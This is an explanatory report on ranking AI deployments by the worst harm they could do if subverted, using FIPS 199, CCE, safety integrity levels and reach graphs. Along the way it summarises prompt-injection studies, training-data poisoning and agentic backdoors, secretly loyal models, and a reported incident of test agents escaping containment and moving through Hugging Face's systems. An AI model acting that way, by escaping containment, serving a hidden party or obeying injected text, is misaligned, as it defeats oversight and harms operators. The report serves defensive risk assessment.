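# Ranking deployed AI systems by the harm they could do if subverted

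## What is ranked, and what it means for an AI system to be subverted

An AI deployment is an AI model together with the tools, data, permissions and human arrangements through which people use it. Organisations that run many deployments, and regulators that oversee many organisations, cannot examine every deployment equally closely, so they sort deployments into tiers that determine how much scrutiny each one gets or which duties its operator has. One way to sort them is by the harm that would follow if a system were subverted, meaning that an attacker or a fault in training turned it to ends its operator never authorised. That harm can be very large even if the system works well and seldom makes mistakes, so a good performance record is little help in deciding where it should rank.

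Suppose a company uses the same large language model in two departments. In marketing, the model drafts emails, but an employee checks, edits and sends them, and the model cannot send anything itself. In accounts, the model works as an agent, which means it acts through software tools. It opens incoming invoices, matches them to orders and pays any invoice under €10,000 without asking anyone. An attacker who gained control of both systems could make the drafting assistant write misleading paragraphs, which an employee may well catch, but could make the invoice agent send them money repeatedly. This difference comes from the agent's permission to pay and the lack of an approval step, which are both properties of the deployment. A ranking of models would have to put the two systems in the same place. Sharing one model across many deployments does, however, create a danger of its own.

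Even how easily a system can be taken over depends on the setting. VentureBeat took an example from test results that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model worked in a constrained coding environment, attacks by planted instructions failed in all 200 attempts. When it operated a computer through the graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

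### Consequence, likelihood and risk

Subversion is any change that makes an AI system pursue goals its operator did not authorise, whether an attacker causes the change or it arises in training. The consequence, C, is the harm subversion would cause. The likelihood, L, is the chance of subversion in a given period, such as a year. Risk is their product, R = L × C.

Ranking by risk and ranking by consequence can give opposite orders, as some invented figures for the company above show. The drafting assistant reads web pages all day, so it might have a 50% chance of being subverted in a year, with damage of €10,000. Its risk is then €5,000 a year. The invoice agent has better defences and a 0.1% chance of being subverted, but a hijacker could push through 200 payments at the €10,000 limit before anyone noticed. Its consequence is €2 million and its risk is €2,000 a year. The drafting assistant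 therefore ranks first by risk, even though subverting the invoice agent would do 200 times as much damage.

A ranking by harm if subverted uses only C, partly because L is hard to estimate when attackers adapt. Likelihood still matters when a company decides which defences to buy. The ranking would be useless if subversion never happened, but it does, by several routes.

### The routes to subversion

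| Route | Who causes it | How long it lasts | How far it extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection: text placed in what a system reads makes it follow someone else's instructions | An outsider who can put text where the system will read it | Usually one session; longer if the text changes the system's stored memory | One session, sometimes one deployment |
| Stolen credentials or altered configuration | An intruder or an insider | Until someone revokes the access or restores the settings | One deployment, or every deployment the credentials open |
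| Poisoned training data, which can leave a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions | Anyone whose text a developer collects for training, or an insider | As long as the model is in use, unless later training wears it away | Every copy carries it; copies that meet the condition act on it |
| Training to serve a hidden party | A state, an executive or another actor with influence over training | The life of the model, and perhaps of its successors | Every copy |
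| Unwanted goals that arise in training | Nobody | Until the developer retrains or withdraws the model | Every copy, though it may show only in some situations |

Researchers have measured prompt injection more than any other route to subversion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded most often against agents that called software tools (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). These are rates per attempt, and attackers can try again. Contestants succeeded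 at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. But they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know so much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Other measurements vary widely. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) lists published success rates as high as 98%, yet its own tests produced no success in 140 valid multi-step trials against two frontier agents. The Decoder gives a success rate for the later Claude Opus 5 of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a general test, and zero across 129 browser scenarios.

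Stronger attackers succeed more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) set 16 cooperating AI agents to search for working injections, with up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted in 87% of scenarios through the first 150 tries and in 66% through the full budget. Three open-weight models, whose internals anyone can download, resisted in 1%. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google places around its models, and the injected request was a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, which a model may refuse less readily than an openly malicious one. The most telling result seems to be that Argon resisted in at least 99% of scenarios through 150 tries when weaker Gemini models ran the search. A success rate therefore applies only to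 a particular combination of attacker, model and setting, and it can go out of date when any of them changes.

An injection can also let an attacker steal credentials. Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs used one injection to get temporary credentials from a publicly accessible agent on an Amazon platform for company agents, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026). The platform's default permissions let anyone with those credentials read, change and delete every other agent in the same account and region. The holder could also rewrite an agent's long-term memory, so that the hijack lasted beyond the original session.

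An attacker who can alter a model's configuration doesn't need a weakness in the model, since it may simply carry out malicious instructions placed in its settings. *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a flaw through which a single phishing link could have led to malicious agents inside a company's workspace. In a model swap, a more drastic version, an intruder trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate one with it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) singles this out as a concern. Signed records of each model file can catch a swap, which checks on the original training data would miss.

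Poisoning works earlier, through the text a model learns from. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that about 250 poisoned documents installed a backdoor at every size, though 100 were too few. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Researchers had long assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would be impractical for a large model. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison a model of any size, but the study tested none above 13 billion parameters.

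Another limitation of these experiments is that the trigger made the model produce gibberish, which is closer to sabotage than to subversion. Banerjee and Aarne define model sabotage as an attacker degrading a model's performance, and model subversion as an attacker embedding behaviour that makes the model itself advance the attacker's interests. Their use of "subversion" is narrower than the definition given earlier because it covers only deliberate changes to the model. A sabotaged invoice agent pays late or stops paying, which its operator notices fairly soon, whereas a subverted one pays the attacker and still handles every other invoice correctly. Lost performance can also count as subversion. Banerjee and Aarne classify a military drone that fails to engage targets bearing a certain marker as subverted, because it fails exactly when that serves the enemy.

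Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted backdoors that make a model take harmful actions rather than produce gibberish. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. When the trigger was present, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued a command to run the attacker's code at least once in 32 tries in 92.7% of test cases. The smallest (0.6 billion) did so in 13.1%. In these tests, 0.1% of the text was poisoned, far more than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. But the largest model still showed some effect at 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens (word fragments), close to the 420,000 or so in those 250 documents. Later training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. It slowly weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors but left the strongest of Hu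 and colleagues' almost intact.

A backdoor sits in every copy of a model, but only the copies that encounter its trigger act on it. Banerjee argues in a separate essay that this limits the danger, because a backdoor triggered by an obscure phrase affects only the places where the phrase occurs, and one that responds to many inputs would probably show up in testing before release. Hu and colleagues' experiments weaken this argument somewhat. Their most effective trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which would occur naturally on that company's machines but might never appear in a test elsewhere.

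A model trained to serve a hidden party may need no trigger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. Demonstrations of simple versions already exist in open-weight models, and these evade audits that examine only inputs and outputs. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a fuller version, in which the model looks for its own opportunities to help that actor. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency for this but might acquire them in the near future. Banerjee adds that such a model could pass its loyalty to its successors, which is a practical concern where developers use existing models to help build new ones.

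Unwanted goals can lead an AI system to behave similarly without anyone directing it. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that no human had run. According to KESQ's *The AI agents never broke in. They logged in* (2026), agents undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their containment environment, got online and moved through Hugging Face's live systems for days, and nobody had picked the targets. A ranking that counted only attackers would have missed this case. Defenders also have less evidence to look for than with a secret loyalty, where they can test for the beneficiary's interests.

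### How subversion differs from error

Ordinary errors are mostly random. Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them wrong, for example by misreading a digit or paying a bill twice. Some mistakes favour the company and others favour the supplier. Most are small, and suppliers and bookkeepers correct many of them. If the average error costs €50 after corrections, the month's 100 errors cost €5,000.

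A subverted agent can choose how and when to cause harm. For example, it can send every payment to one account, keep each just under the approval limit, wait for a holiday weekend and report that all is well. In a smaller example from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, a planted email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary the user had asked for.

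Let A be the set of actions open to a deployment, h(a) the harm that action a would do, and p(a) the probability that a given error takes the form of a. The expected harm of an error is Σ p(a)h(a). The most harm a subverted system can do with one action is the maximum of h(a) over A. This maximum does not depend on how likely errors are, so halving the agent's error rate would not change it, but removing the agent's permission to pay new accounts might lower it a great deal.

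Accuracy tests are therefore a poor guide to this kind of harm, and they may not even detect subversion. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The contrast has exceptions. Some errors repeat, as when a software fault causes a system to misread every invoice from one supplier, although nobody has aimed them where they would do the most harm. A subverted system may also do much less harm than the maximum possible, because thieves want money more than damage, some backdoors can perform only one fixed action, and an attacker who hopes to stay hidden may hold back.

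Looking at actions one at a time can also set the ceiling too low. Kurakin and colleagues point out that listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine administrative tasks, but together they make a ransomware attack. A has to include sequences of actions, even when every step looks harmless.

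## Scoring the severity of the worst outcome

To rank deployments by the worst thing each could do, an organisation needs a scale of severity, meaning how bad a single outcome is. The scale has to cover outcomes as different as a stolen payroll file and a burst pressure vessel. Governments and engineers built several such scales long before AI agents existed. Some score the information a system holds, others score the event an attacker could cause, and others score the failure of a safeguard. What a scale scores largely determines how well it works for a hijacked agent.

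### FIPS 199 and the high-water mark

US federal agencies rate their information systems, apart from national security systems, by a method usually called FIPS 199. It comes from NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004); NIST is the US government's standards agency. An agency first lists the types of information on a system. For each type, it asks how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality (someone discloses the information without permission), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) or availability (people cannot get at it). The answer is low, moderate or high:

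- Low means a limited effect, such as minor financial loss or minor harm to people.
- Moderate means a serious effect, such as significant financial loss, or significant harm to people short of death or life-threatening injury.
- High means a severe or catastrophic effect, such as major financial loss, loss of life, or an organisation that can no longer perform one of its main functions.

The result is a security category, SC, which NIST writes like this:

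SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

A system usually holds several types of information. For each of the three objectives, its rating is the highest among its information types, which NIST calls the high-water mark. This can be written as S(o) = max over i of v(i, o), where v(i, o) is the rating of information type i for objective o. A companion standard, FIPS 200, then sets the system's overall level to the highest of the three S(o) ratings.

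The invoice agent from the previous section might hold supplier records and a table of published tax rates. A reasonable rating would be:

SC supplier records = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

SC tax rates = {(confidentiality, NA), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}

SC invoice agent = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}

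"NA" means not applicable, since nobody can leak a public table. The agent comes out as a moderate-impact system.

Rating a system by its information works tolerably for the invoice agent, because a forged invoice and a hijacked agent do much the same damage by sending money to a thief. It works badly for a scheduling assistant that stores only meeting times but runs under the finance director's account, which can also approve payments. Every rating is low, because tampering with the meeting times only makes people miss meetings. But someone who hijacks the assistant can approve payments, and the ratings leave out that harm because it comes from the assistant's authority.

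NIST made this omission knowingly. In a footnote to the standard, it acknowledges that running programs also need protection and could have ratings of their own, but it assumes "in the interest of simplification" that the information ratings already capture the worst case. That assumption was fair for software that did a fixed job, but it is a poor one for an agent that can choose among many actions.

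The standard leaves room for judgement. In one of its examples, a power plant's control system is initially rated low for confidentiality, but the managers raise the rating to moderate because a breach could expose how the system works. The finance director's assistant could have its rating raised in the same way, but only if someone noticed what its account could do.

More recent US guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), draws the missing distinction. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, whereas in what the agencies call a control incident, an AI system is the source. Their examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments and unauthorised movements of physical machinery. Their definition excludes actions caused by a prompt injection or an intentional backdoor, because they treat those actions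 as instructed. That exclusion may help investigators, who need to know the cause, but it doesn't suit a ranking by consequence, because a theft does the same harm whether or not the AI system was instructed to commit it.

### Assuming that the attacker is already inside

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy research centre, developed a method for power grids and other critical infrastructure that starts from the event rather than the data. The laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) assumes that if a skilled and determined adversary targets such a system, the network "can and will be penetrated".

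The method, CCE for short, has four phases. A team of engineers and security staff first identifies which events would be catastrophic for the organisation. It then maps the systems and dependencies behind each event. In the third phase, it works out what an attacker would need to know and control to cause the event. Finally, it looks for engineering or process changes that would make the event impossible. Where it finds none, it uses the results of the third phase to detect an attack in preparation.

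Teams using CCE score severity in the first phase. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell the team to assume that the attacker has physical and network access, every credential, a good understanding of the process and ample resources. The team sets a threshold for a significant event, such as an outage costing more than $1 million to repair, and lists events that could cross it. It draws ideas from past accidents, natural disasters and attacks, then removes any event that nobody could cause digitally.

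Each remaining event gets a score of 0, 1, 3 or 5 on each of several criteria, and each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. Freeman and colleagues illustrate this with a real accident. A new power plant lost electricity, which disabled its control system. The backup oil pumps failed to start, and a steam turbine coasted to a stop without lubrication. Repairs cost $12 million, and lost income came to another $30 million.

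| Criterion | Weight | What earns the top score of 5 | Turbine's score | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area impacted | 3 | More than 1,500 megawatts of customer load lost | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | Customers without power for five days or more, or supply out for over a month | 5 | 15 |
| Attack breadth | 3 | Many parts of the system hit, with recovery time unknown | 3 | 9 |
| System integrity | 2 | The owner can restore the system but cannot be confident that it is sound | 3 | 6 |
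| Safety | 2 | A definite risk that may include loss of life | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | A cash crisis that could bankrupt the organisation | 3 | 3 |

The total is 38 points out of 70, or 54%. Events that score above a cut-off chosen by the team become high-consequence events and go on to the later phases. Although the example was an accident, the team could score it like an attack because the criteria mostly measure effects. The attack breadth criterion does refer to attacks, so there the team considered which systems the failure could have affected. The score depends heavily on the weights. With these weights, deaths alone would contribute at most 10 of the 70 points, but Freeman and colleagues expect each organisation to set weights that reflect its own priorities.

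CCE suits a hijacked agent better than FIPS 199 does, because it starts by assuming that the attacker holds every credential. That is close to what subversion means, and the team then has to work out which limits would still hold. A hijacker could exceed the invoice agent's €10,000 limit if it is only an instruction in the agent's settings, but not if the bank refuses larger payments from that account. A daily cap at the bank would be the kind of change the team looks for in CCE's fourth phase, because it reduces the harm in the worst outcome without making the agent harder to hijack.

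The criteria need more adaptation than the premise. They describe power cuts, so an event scores highly when something visibly stops working, but a subverted agent may do damage while everything appears to run normally. A year of unnoticed theft would score zero for area and duration. But the system integrity criterion carries over well. An owner who suspects a backdoor can reinstall the model in minutes and still not trust it, which meets the condition for the top score.

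The effort required is another obstacle. Freeman and colleagues call the process "a considerable undertaking", and Idaho National Laboratory runs the most intensive version with organisations whose services are highly critical to national security. A company with several hundred agents could hardly convene a team of engineers for each one. It could borrow a short list of criteria and the assumption that the attacker is already inside, use them to rank its agents, and apply the full procedure only to the few that rank highest.

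### Safety integrity levels

Industrial safety engineers judge severity by asking what happens if a protective device fails. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, assigns each safety function, such as an automatic shutdown that keeps a vessel from bursting, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. At SIL 1, a function that operates only on demand must have less than a one in 10 chance of failing when the plant needs it. The limit is one in 100 at SIL 2, one in 1,000 at SIL 3 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

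Suppose pressure in a chemical reactor would rise to a dangerous level once every 10 years, and a burst could kill several workers. The company decides it can tolerate one burst in 2,000 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in every 200 demands, a probability of 0.005, which requires SIL 2. The frequency of accidents is F = D × P, where D is how often the danger arises and P is the probability that the safety function fails when it does. Here F = 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year.

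Engineers account for severity by setting a lower tolerable frequency for worse accidents. The level therefore measures how reliable the protection must be and reflects the harm only indirectly. Aviation uses a related set of assurance levels for aircraft software and electronics.

The standard deals mainly with random and systematic faults. Random faults, such as a valve wearing out, have failure rates that engineers can estimate. Systematic faults, such as a design mistake or a software bug, have no useful failure rate, so the standard requires stricter development methods at higher levels. An adversary is neither kind of fault, and the failure probabilities behind the levels do not include one, although the 2010 edition calls for a security analysis where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable.

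Suppose, for example, that an AI agent controls the reactor's temperature and can also change the pressure at which the shutdown triggers. A hijacker raises the trigger point first and then the temperature. The danger and the failure of the protection now occur together, so multiplying D by P no longer gives the frequency of accidents. That frequency now depends on how often someone hijacks the agent. A 1% chance per year would be 20 times the frequency the company was willing to tolerate, even though the shutdown still meets SIL 2 on paper. Intruders have attacked such protection before. In 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

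The agent should have no access to the shutdown. Even without that access, the original calculation would be too optimistic, because a hijacked agent could create dangerous pressure every day instead of once in 10 years. Safety integrity levels are still useful because, unlike FIPS 199, they make assessors look at whatever stands between a misbehaving system and the harm. For the invoice agent, that would be the bank's payment cap, and assessors would need to check whether it would hold against someone trying to get around it.

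### Consequence first, or expected harm?

FIPS 199 and CCE both rate consequences before anyone estimates how likely an attack is. One reason is that the likelihood is poorly known. The previous section ranked the drafting assistant above the invoice agent by risk, assuming the invoice agent had a 0.1% chance of subversion. At 0.25% the two would be level, and at 0.3% the order would reverse. Nobody can estimate the chance of subversion that precisely, partly because it depends heavily on the attacker, as Kurakin and colleagues found.

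Attackers also respond to defences. If the company concentrates its defences on the drafting assistant, the invoice agent, which was always the more profitable target, becomes relatively easier to attack. Last year's figures are then too low for the deployments where subversion would do the most harm. Permissions are much easier to establish, since the company grants them itself. Consequence estimates also involve guesswork, and Freeman and colleagues warn that members of one team may score the same event differently, but an attacker cannot raise a payment cap by switching to a better attack.

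The usual objection is that ranking by consequence leads organisations to overprotect against remote scenarios. Almost any system can be connected to a disaster with enough imagination, so if the ranking ignores likelihood, most deployments end up in the top tier and the tiers no longer help anyone decide which systems need attention. Organisations may also spend money on the wrong protections. Suppose the company can afford either to halve the invoice agent's chance of subversion, from 0.1% to 0.05%, or to cut the drafting assistant's from 50% to 10%. The first option saves an expected €1,000 a year and the second €4,000.

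Neither method ignores likelihood altogether, which weakens the objection. NIST intends its categories for use alongside information about threats and vulnerabilities. A CCE team discards events that no digital attack could cause, and in the third phase, once the list is short, it examines what an attacker would have to do. There is also a good reason not to average the very worst outcomes. A company that loses €1,000 in most years can treat that as a running cost, but one that goes bankrupt has no later years over which to spread the loss.

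The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, convened experts from government, industry, academia and civil society, who leaned towards combining likelihood with severity. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers as categories based on expected harm, each with responses that developers commit to in advance. It cites nuclear power and aviation, where combining likelihood and severity is established practice. In its example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95% and 5% might make both unacceptable.

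Setting tiers by expected harm requires deciding how bad one kind of harm is relative to another. In the example, if the same amount of expected harm marks both cut-offs, a serious harm must count as between 17 and 95 times as bad as an insignificant one (0.85 ÷ 0.05 and 0.95 ÷ 0.01). The percentages are only illustrations, but anyone designing a real scheme would have to choose such a number. Caputo and colleagues want governments and public deliberation, rather than AI companies, to decide how much risk society accepts.

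The approach of Caputo and colleagues has the practical advantage of showing what a defence achieves. A developer can estimate how far a measure reduces the chance or severity of harm, compare that with its price, and choose the cheapest combination that brings the system into an acceptable tier. A better injection filter doesn't change a system's place in a ranking by consequence, because the worst outcome stays the same. Caputo and colleagues would eventually weigh a system's benefits too, but they judge that nobody can yet measure those well enough.

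They also acknowledge that numerical estimates for some risks have unacceptably large error bars. For those risks, they would have developers work through representative scenarios to place systems in tiers. Where that also fails, they would rely on the system's capabilities. They add safety margins for borderline cases, with wider margins where measurement is worse or the potential harm is greater. If attackers can remove or get around protective measures, as they currently can, an extremely capable system may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever measures its developer applies. This last step is close to CCE's reasoning because it disregards defences that an attacker can defeat.

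Much of the disagreement comes from the sides having different decisions in mind. Caputo and colleagues are mostly concerned with whether a developer should release a frontier model, and with which safeguards, so they need some idea of how much a safeguard helps. An organisation deciding which of its 300 agents to examine first has less information and less at stake in each choice. It seems better for that organisation to rank its agents first by the severity of the worst outcome, then use expected harm to guide spending once the examination has produced some evidence about likelihood. Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity one of the areas best suited to numerical estimates because it has a long record of reported incidents. That record may be a weak guide to agents, which are new and whose attackers now use AI as well.

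### Impact levels in NIST's work on AI

NIST is adapting its security rules to AI through control overlays. An overlay adjusts NIST's general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, for one kind of system. The catalogue comes with sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, so a system's FIPS 199 rating normally determines which set an organisation starts from.

For AI, NIST has so far skipped that step. Its January 2026 outline of the overlay for predictive AI assumes that the systems are moderate-impact and that the organisation already has the moderate set of controls in place (NIST, 2026). The outline makes this assumption for both of its use cases, predicting when machinery needs maintenance and screening job applicants. This is sensible for drafting, because NIST can concentrate on what AI adds, but it does not rank systems by severity. An organisation that treated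 the assumption as a finding would give an agent that only sorts public documents the same starting controls as one that could shut down a power station. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

The outline does address authority, through a control called least privilege, which gives people and software only the access their task requires. The draft explicitly applies it to AI agents. Applied properly, it would take the finance director's payment rights away from the scheduling assistant, so it can directly reduce the severity of the worst outcome. But every moderate-impact system receives this control, and the system's rating does not change based on how much authority remains.

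NIST plans a separate volume on single agents and groups of agents working together. *COSAiS Use Cases* describes agent systems as able to make decisions and act with limited human supervision. Yet the stated focus of *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) is still the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. (The new title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told US departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, then postponed it to the spring or early summer of 2026. On 20 October 2026, the January outline was still the newest document on the project's page. NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

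NIST's other recent work also sets no common severity scale. A draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) released on 9 November focuses on attacks against agents and sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs. This helps defenders recognise an attack, but an injection that deletes a calendar entry could fall in the same category as one that empties a bank account. NIST, NSA and CISA come closer to a severity scale in their guidance on control incidents. They advise organisations to set up severity scoring before an incident happens, and suggest basing the scores on what the agent did and how far it affected internal or outside systems. They list a common set of scores as future work.

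## What a subverted system can reach

A deployment's reach is the systems, data, money and people it can affect with the authority it holds. An organisation has to map this reach before it can say what the worst outcome is. For example, a finance director's scheduling assistant might store nothing valuable but run under an account that can approve payments. To rate it properly, someone would have to work out everything a hijacker could do with that account.

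### Mapping reach

The map starts with what the deployment holds directly: its credentials, its tools, the data stores it can read or change, its spending rights, and its outbound channels (any way of sending information outside the organisation). The list should record everything the credentials allow, which is often far more than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) calls this an agent's effective authority, meaning every operation the agent can carry out on each resource, either directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. The paper gives the example of a coding assistant asked to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository (a project's store of code). The assistant needs two read-only tools, but if its user logs in with a classic access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of them with write access,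 in every repository the user can access.

The next step is to add whatever each item gives access to. For example, permission to change a website's code can amount to control of the live site if a program publishes every change automatically, and the site may store the password to a customer database.

Finally, a subverted system can reach the people and programs that act on the deployment's output. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, describes gatekeeping, where an agent cannot read sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. To get the data, a hijacker would only need to make the agent approve an accomplice's request.

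Together these items form a directed graph. Each node is something a hijacker could use, such as a credential, a program, a person or an operation on a resource. Reading a database and changing it are separate nodes, because one may be possible without the other. An arrow from u to v means that control over u gives control over v. The reach of a deployment d is then:

R(d) = {v : a path leads from d to v}

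To find what a subverted system can reach, an assessor starts at the agent, adds every node its arrows lead to, and repeats this from the new nodes until there are no more to add.

The graph can easily exaggerate an agent's reach. In a company where everyone emails everyone, arrows through people would soon connect every agent to the chief executive. Parisel's own graph, which links agents to one another, keeps an arrow only if two agents can interact and their permissions span enough of the organisation. The span between two resources is F × 2^−(2D+1), where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, with the whole company at depth 0, and F is a sensitivity multiplier between 1 and 2. With F at 1, the span is 0.5 for resources in different divisions and 0.125 for resources in the same division but different teams. Each company chooses its own cut-off for the span, so two companies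 with identical agents could draw different graphs. The span measures distance within the organisation and ignores how harmful an operation is.

A simpler test seems better for a ranking by consequence. An arrow through a person stays unless that person has independent information and normally uses it to check. An approval button is weak evidence of checking. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably legitimate, but someone who approves nearly everything may not notice an illegitimate request.

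The map also goes out of date. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that if an update to a remote tool server adds a tool for deleting repositories, almost all applications that use MCP make it available to their agents without asking anyone. *MCP-38* (2026) describes how permissions can also build up more slowly, as new features add them and nobody withdraws them when a feature is removed.

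### The worst single action

Let A(d) be the set of actions for which R(d) contains everything the action needs. For each action a, let s(a) be its severity and u(a) the share of the harm that people can undo afterwards. The worst single action scores:

W(d) = max over a in A(d) of s(a) × (1 − u(a))

An action here can be a short sequence of steps with one result, such as reading a mailbox and then publishing its contents. The formula leaves out harm that builds up through repetition, which depends on how fast the agent acts and how soon someone stops it.

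Suppose an online shop has a customer-support agent that can read the support mailbox, issue refunds of up to €500 and write to the shop's code repository. It also drafts replies, which employees check and send. A program publishes every change in the repository to the live shop, which can read and change the customer database. The figures below are invented.

| Worst actions | Permissions needed | Severity | Share undone | Harm left |
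|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the customer database | Repository | €3,000,000 | 95%, from backups | €150,000 |
| Copy the customer database to an outsider | Repository | €1,500,000 | 0% | €1,500,000 |
| Publish the mailbox on the shop's website | Mailbox and repository | €300,000 | 0% | €300,000 |
| Pay a false refund at the limit | Refunds | €500 | 40% | €300 |

W is €1.5 million. It stays the same if the shop withdraws either the agent's permission to issue refunds or its access to the mailbox, but falls to €300 if the shop withdraws write access to the repository. That access therefore determines the agent's rank, although a manager reading the list of permissions might well worry about refunds first, because they move money. The database, which accounts for the two most severe outcomes, isn't on the list.

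The shop may not have to withdraw the permission completely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which an organisation can narrow an agent's authority: the tools it sees, whether the current step needs a tool, the object or amount in a request, the data that comes back, and the authority it passes to sub-agents. The shop could limit the agent to editing the text of help pages and block any file that the live site runs as code. Like the bank's cap on the invoice agent's payments, the block has to be enforced outside the agent. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues generally that nobody can misuse a credential the agent never received, however well the agent reasons or evades controls. W therefore doesn't rise just because the shop installs a more capable model, unless that model can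 find a path the map missed.

Temporary permissions are harder to score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent to what its current task needs and adjusting the limit as the task changes. Parkinson and colleagues propose a small permanent baseline and a wider envelope of authority that the agent can borrow from for a limited time and at a rising cost. A hijacked agent could request anything in the envelope, so the envelope should determine the agent's rank. Time limits and budgets restrict how long the agent holds the extra authority, but one harmful action may take only seconds.

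### How much of the harm can be undone

The factor 1 − u(a) changes the order of the actions in the example. By severity alone, wiping the database is twice as bad as copying it, but restoring from backups would undo all but a twentieth of the damage. *POLAR* (2026), a system for screening agents' tool calls, uses a similar factor. It scores reversibility from 0 to 1 and, where someone can compensate for an action but not undo it, reduces the score by the loss that would remain.

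*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the party that acted can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A leak fails the last condition because people who have seen the published file still know what it said after it is deleted, so u is zero for both leaks in the example.

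Irreversible actions appear to be common among agents' tools. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and judged that 333 had no external effect. They labelled 115 of the other 203 irreversible. These labels are drafts and probably understate irreversibility. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were less reversible.

The experiments also show why the existence of an undo command is weak evidence that an action can be reversed. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit, but it also erased changes that someone else had made since. Deleting a database table that an agent had created destroyed a row added later, even though the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

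Subversion makes recovery even less certain. Waghmare and Sufi ask whether the party that acted can reverse the action, but a hijacked agent has no reason to do so. A hijacker may also destroy the backups first. If the live shop's credentials can delete the backups, u for wiping the database falls from 95% to zero and W doubles to €3 million. An assessor should therefore count a means of recovery only if the deployment cannot alter or delete it.

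### Why combinations matter more than counts

Suppose the shop withdraws access to the repository, then lets the support agent send its own replies to save employees' time. The agent again has three permissions, but it can now email the mailbox's contents to an outsider, so W rises from €300 to €300,000. Sending email did not look dangerous by itself, and reading the mailbox did little harm while the agent could not pass on what it read.

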